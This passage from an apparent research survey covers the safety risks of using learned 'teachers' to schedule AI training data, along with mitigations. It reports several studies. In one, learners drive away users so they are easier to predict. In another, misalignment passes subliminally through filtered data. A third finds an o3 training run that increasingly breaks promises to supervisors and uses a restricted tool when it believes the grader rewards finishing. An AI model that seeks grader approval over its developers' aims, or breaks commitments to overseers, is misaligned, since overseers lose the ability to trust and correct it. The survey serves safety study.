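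A teacher that chooses problems can change this covariance. Suppose half of a student's answers are long. Long answers earn 0.2 more than short ones on algebra problems and 0.2 less on geometry problems. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 for algebra and −0.05 for geometry, so it is zero for an equal mixture, and training favours neither long nor short answers. If the teacher picks 80 per cent algebra, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.03, and the student's answers get longer. The same could happen with any habit that happens to go with success on the chosen problems.

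### Gaining reward by changing the data

In the cases so far, the reward measures too little, but a learner can also score well by changing what it will be measured on. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe a news recommender that designers judge by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. The incentive to drive users away is always present, but it stays hidden if the learning algorithm cannot learn from later benefits. They showed that changing the algorithm can reveal the incentive, even when the measure of performance stays the same.

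In one of their tests, a learner predicts two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but removes the first number's entire variance from the next step's error. In the other test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but having cooperated adds a full point at the next step. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers set the agent to value only the current reward, so it should defect.

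Ordinary learning algorithms mostly behaved as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop, a second learning process that adjusts the first. They mainly used population-based training, which trains many learners at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies their settings. With large populations, learners often sacrificed current performance to make later steps easier. Using REINFORCE as the outer loop had a similar effect when it optimized rewards over more than one step. Q-learning kept cooperating in three of five runs without an outer loop, so other causes are possible.

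In a simulated news service, population-based training raised the recommender's accuracy faster than ordinary training did, and also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only once accuracy exceeded 60 per cent. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that recommendations change users, so it shows what an outer loop can do under that condition but not how common the condition is.

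A reinforcement-learning teacher is an outer loop around the student, and the 2018 teacher learned by REINFORCE. That teacher could not change its measure because the held-out set was fixed, but the risk appears when the held-out data come from a source the student can affect, such as recent conversations with users who may leave if the student serves them badly.

A teacher rewarded for learning progress could also earn reward without producing lasting gains. Matiisen and colleagues' teacher earns a reward for any change in a task's score, up or down. If the student's score drops 10 points and then recovers, the teacher is rewarded for 20 points of change. Counting drops as negative makes the two changes cancel, but only if both are measured. *Actor-Curator* measures a problem's change only in steps where it picked that problem, so a problem that the student relearns with each practice and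 forgets in between would look useful every time. These possibilities follow from the formulas, and no one has reported seeing them in practice.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment so that when one learner changes its environment, another gets the benefit. In the two small tests, it reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training in most settings, but it didn't work well in the simulated news service. It has a further drawback for teachers, whose job is to change the student. If every teacher passed its student on after a few steps, none would gain from teaching a prerequisite whose benefits come later.

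### Rewards that pull toward the wrong belief

*The Alignment Problem in Curriculum Learning* (Sheller and Shafto, 2024) finds that a teacher can mislead a student even if the teacher's reward is highest when the student learns exactly the right thing. In the paper's idealized setup, the learner spreads its belief over several hypotheses and updates by Bayes' rule, taking into account that the teacher chose the data. The teacher plans some number of steps ahead to raise a reward that depends on the learner's beliefs.

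When the reward is the learner's probability for the true hypothesis, the learner converges on the truth, and a teacher that plans infinitely far ahead makes the same choices as one that doesn't plan. Sheller and Shafto then added a hypothesis that the teacher should steer the learner away from. The reward became ten times the learner's distance from the bad hypothesis, minus its distance from the true one. The distance from a hypothesis is 2(1 − p), where p is the learner's probability for it.

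| Learner's belief | True | Bad | Neutral | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 16.0 − 0.4 = 15.6 |
| Mostly neutral | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 19.0 − 1.9 = 17.1 |
| Certain of the truth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.0 − 0 = 20.0 |

This teacher still gets its highest reward when the learner fully believes the true hypothesis. But it gets more reward from a learner that has rejected both the true and the bad hypothesis than from one that is mostly right. In the simulations, teachers that planned one or two steps ahead sometimes lowered the learner's belief in the truth, but planning further ahead reduced the problem. The risk is greatest when the bad hypothesis is close to the true one, because the same data then support or undermine both.

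The warning about heavy penalties probably applies to language models too, although the mathematics does not carry over directly because these models are not Bayesian learners with a short list of hypotheses. A teacher that loses a lot of reward whenever its student gives a dangerous answer might choose data that make the student also refuse similar but harmless questions.

### Data written by a teacher

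A teacher that writes data can pass on traits that a reader will not find in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, prompted a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only the sequences that fit a strict format and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The copy became much more likely to express a preference for owls, although owls never appeared in the data.

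Misaligned behavior spread in the same way. A model made misaligned by fine-tuning wrote out its reasoning for a set of problems. The researchers kept only the examples that were correct and looked harmless, but students trained on them still became misaligned. Language-model classifiers could not reliably detect the hidden traits, and neither could the researchers when they read many examples.

The effect occurs only when the two models start from the same base model. Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also affected each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues proved that if two models share their starting parameters, one small enough gradient step on anything the first model produces moves the second toward the first.

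Teachers that write data often meet this condition. In SOAR, the teacher and student start as copies of the same model, and in SEAL one model is both teacher and student. The theorem is about a student that learns to imitate the teacher's output, so it applies most directly to SEAL, which fine-tunes the model on text it wrote. SOAR's student writes its own answers and learns from their scores, and nobody seems to have tested whether traits can pass through the teacher's questions alone. A teacher with a different base model should greatly reduce the risk, although its text might suit the student less well.

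Testing the student only for the teacher's own traits may miss part of the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can end up with a related trait instead. When the teacher preferred vermilion, the student's preferences for red and scarlet eventually grew more than its preference for vermilion.

A teacher that writes no training data can also cause such problems, because the order of the data alone can change what a student learns.

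### Varied training and reward-seeking

For students that learn by reinforcement learning, the schedule also determines how varied the problems are. Practicing on many kinds of problem gives a student less chance to rely on the quirks of one, but recent work on reward-seeking complicates the idea that more variety is safer. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what its grader (the process that scores its answers) will reward, even when its developers want something different.

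*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. As a rough illustration, suppose a student trains for 10,000 steps. With one kind of environment, a skill specific to that environment and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards both get 10,000 steps of practice. With 100 kinds, each specific skill gets 100 steps, while the general habit still gets 10,000. In the model, with enough diversity, reward-seeking becomes dominant even if it was very unlikely at the start. Useful general skills, such as careful checking, should benefit from variety for the same reason. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits spread.

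Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves like one that shares its developers' aims whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. The table shows how often the models broke the promise. Both models came from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.

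| Point in the run | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. On 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely to side with the grader as training progressed, while its preferences between other authorities changed little.

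This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew in that run, but it compares amounts of training, not degrees of variety, so support for the prediction about variety is still mostly theoretical. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

Højmark and colleagues also argue that widening the training distribution may not remove reward-seeking once it exists, since a competent reward-seeker scores as well as a model with the intended aims. A teacher whose reward is the student's score therefore gets no information about which kind of student it is producing. Developers have to measure this separately. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), recommends testing checkpoints during training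 instead of waiting until the end.

### Broader rewards

The obvious remedy for a narrow reward is to measure more. In the rare-class example, averaging the accuracies of the two groups reverses the ranking of the students. The main difficulty is that this requires more test data. With only ten rare images, an accuracy of 60 per cent has a standard error of 15 points, so the new reward would be very noisy. Reducing the error to 2 points takes 600 rare images. A language model may have dozens of abilities to protect, each requiring its own test, and all the tests must be run every time the teacher's reward is computed.

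SEAL lost accuracy on earlier passages, which its reward did not cover, and this shows that rewards need to be broader. The SOAR experiments suggest that what a reward measures also matters. The questions stayed more varied when the reward was based on measured gains than when it was based on a proxy for difficulty.

There is some evidence that rewarding good traits directly has wide effects. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) replicated an OpenAI study that rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction. With GPT-OSS-20B, the traits improved even in fields outside the training data, and results on alignment benchmarks improved too. The effects were much weaker with two other models, which the researchers attribute to the quality of their data and to less room for improvement. These experiments rewarded the student itself. It is unclear whether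 adding scores for the student's traits to a teacher's reward would work as well, because the teacher can influence those traits only through the data it picks.

Developers should keep some tests out of the teacher's reward, however broad that reward is, because a test used to train the teacher is no longer an independent check.

### Sampling floors

A floor guarantees each group of data a minimum share, whatever the teacher's policy would choose. This is needed because reinforcement learning tends to narrow a policy's choices. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a language model that learned to propose research ideas and earned rewards when they worked. Late in training, 119 of 128 sampled proposals were one of two simple ideas. The average reward had risen, but the best results had not improved.

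*Actor-Curator* includes two such protections. Its theoretical version gives every problem a minimum probability, and a fixed random process draws the candidates. These are meant to keep the reward estimates reliable and the coverage wide, and the paper does not test whether they protect rare abilities.

A floor on the probability of keeping each example still lets a teacher shrink a class's share of the training data. Suppose a keep-or-drop teacher must keep every example with a probability of at least 0.1. If a class makes up 1 per cent of the arriving data, and the teacher keeps its examples with probability 0.1 and all others with probability 0.9, the class falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 99 × 0.9), or about 0.11 per cent, of the student's training data. Only a floor on the share itself would prevent this.

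Floors also reduce the teacher's control. With 52 domains and a floor of half a per cent for each, 26 per cent of the data is fixed in advance. A floor protects only groups that have been explicitly defined, so a minimum share for medical text does not ensure that any of it concerns rare diseases. Even when a floor guarantees practice on a group, other data can still undo what the student learned.

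### Limits on actions and safety constraints

Designers can also restrict what the teacher may do. A teacher that only selects from reviewed data cannot write hidden signals into new text, and a teacher that sets two shares is easier to check than one that sets 52. The Data Mixing Agent did about as well with two shares as with 52. But limiting the teacher to existing data would not have worked for SOAR, because its student needed questions that no existing set supplied.

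Limiting the size of each change is a weaker protection, because small changes add up. *Actor-Curator* discourages large changes in the teacher's choices from one update to the next, which keeps training stable. But if each update could raise a problem's weight by 20 per cent, 20 updates could raise it 38-fold. A limit on the total distance from an approved mixture would prevent this, but it would also exclude any good schedule outside the limit.

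*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) provides the strongest demonstration of restricting the teacher's actions. Its system, CISR, trains students that could do damage while they learn, such as robots. The teacher decides only which of a few safeguards to use and when. Each safeguard rescues the student when it gets into a dangerous situation. Since every safeguard should keep the student safe, a bad teacher can slow the student down but not endanger it.

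A second guarantee covers the period after training, when the safeguards are gone. If in 100 attempts a student with a safeguard needs at most two rescues and fails at most once, it will fail at most three times in 100 without the safeguard, since at worst every rescue would have been a failure.

In one experiment, students learned to land a simulated spacecraft. The "narrow" safeguard made the landing pad easier to find but kept students away from much of the environment. The "wide" safeguard let them explore more of the environment but made the pad harder to find. The learned teacher started with the narrow safeguard and switched to the wide one. The results are averages over ten students for each method.

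| Teaching | Successful landings | Failures after training | Number of failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 90.1% | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |
| Narrow only | 72.4% | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide only | 81.4% | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| Learned sequence | 88.4% | 10.5% | 1.6 |

The learned sequence nearly eliminated failures during training and lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points. The same teacher also worked for students with noisy sensors (86.7 per cent success, against 85.5 without safeguards) and for students with a smaller network (92.2 against 92.4).

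Although training with the teacher was safe, the student failed slightly more often afterwards than one trained without it. Turchetta and colleagues also had to supply the safeguards. It is reasonable to assume that a robot can have a device that stops it before it hits a wall. The equivalent for a language model would be a list of data mixtures that are all acceptable in any order, and checking such a list requires forecasts that are hard to make.

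### Freezing the teacher and replaying its schedule

A teacher that keeps learning can change after developers have tested it. If they freeze it before the main training run, they use the same policy they tested. Freezing takes no extra computation, but the teacher can no longer adapt if it suits the new student badly. Once frozen, the 2018 teacher still helped new students, while the 2020 reweighting teacher harmed them. Even with a frozen policy, the schedule still depends on how the student responds.

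Developers can also limit the teacher's influence by replaying an audited schedule. They record the schedule from one run, review it, remove anything they object to and train a fresh student on the result. The teacher then influences the new student only through what remains in the schedule. Training fresh students on SOAR's saved questions is a small example. For a large model, this requires a second full training run, and the schedule cannot adapt if the new student develops differently.

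How closely the second student will match the first is also uncertain. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the same small language model 60 times, using the same prompts in the same order each time. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9. The results ranged from models that claimed to have feelings to one that praised its own answers as complete and well structured. This is an extreme case, because small random differences in the early answers changed the rewards, which then amplified the differences, and Zhong calls it a toy project. But any student that learns from its own answers generates part of its training data during the run, so a full record has to include those answers and their scores. A developer who reuses only the list of problems should test the new student as thoroughly as the first.

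A recording also does not protect against hidden signals in text that the teacher wrote. Cloud and colleagues' students picked up such signals from a fixed and filtered dataset.

### Replacing the policy with a simple rule

The last option is to use what the teacher found and discard the network. In CISR, the policy was a simple rule from the start, made up of a list of safeguards and two thresholds for each switch between them. The teacher moves to the next safeguard when the student's average return is high enough and the student triggers the current safeguard rarely enough. A policy with K switches has 3K + 1 parameters, so one that switches once has four, and anyone can read them. Turchetta and colleagues call this class of policies simplistic, but in their Frozen Lake task, a grid world with hazards, a rule tuned on 30 earlier students trained new ones faster than the bandit teacher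 of Matiisen and colleagues.

Other teachers have been replaced with simpler rules after training. Lu and colleagues replaced a learned objective with a formula that worked as well, and Weber and colleagues matched a teacher's gain with weights that depended only on the step number. Developers can look for such a rule by running the tests for a learned schedule and keeping only the parts that matter. The search takes effort, and the rule may not recover all of the teacher's performance. When a rule does perform as well as the network, developers have little reason to use a network that is harder to understand.

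A readable rule can still be a bad one. Self-paced learning leaves out correct but unusual examples, and a rule chosen because it matches a teacher on overall accuracy may give too little weight to the rare class, as the teacher did. But a reader can see which examples a readable rule will leave out and change the rule before the student trains.
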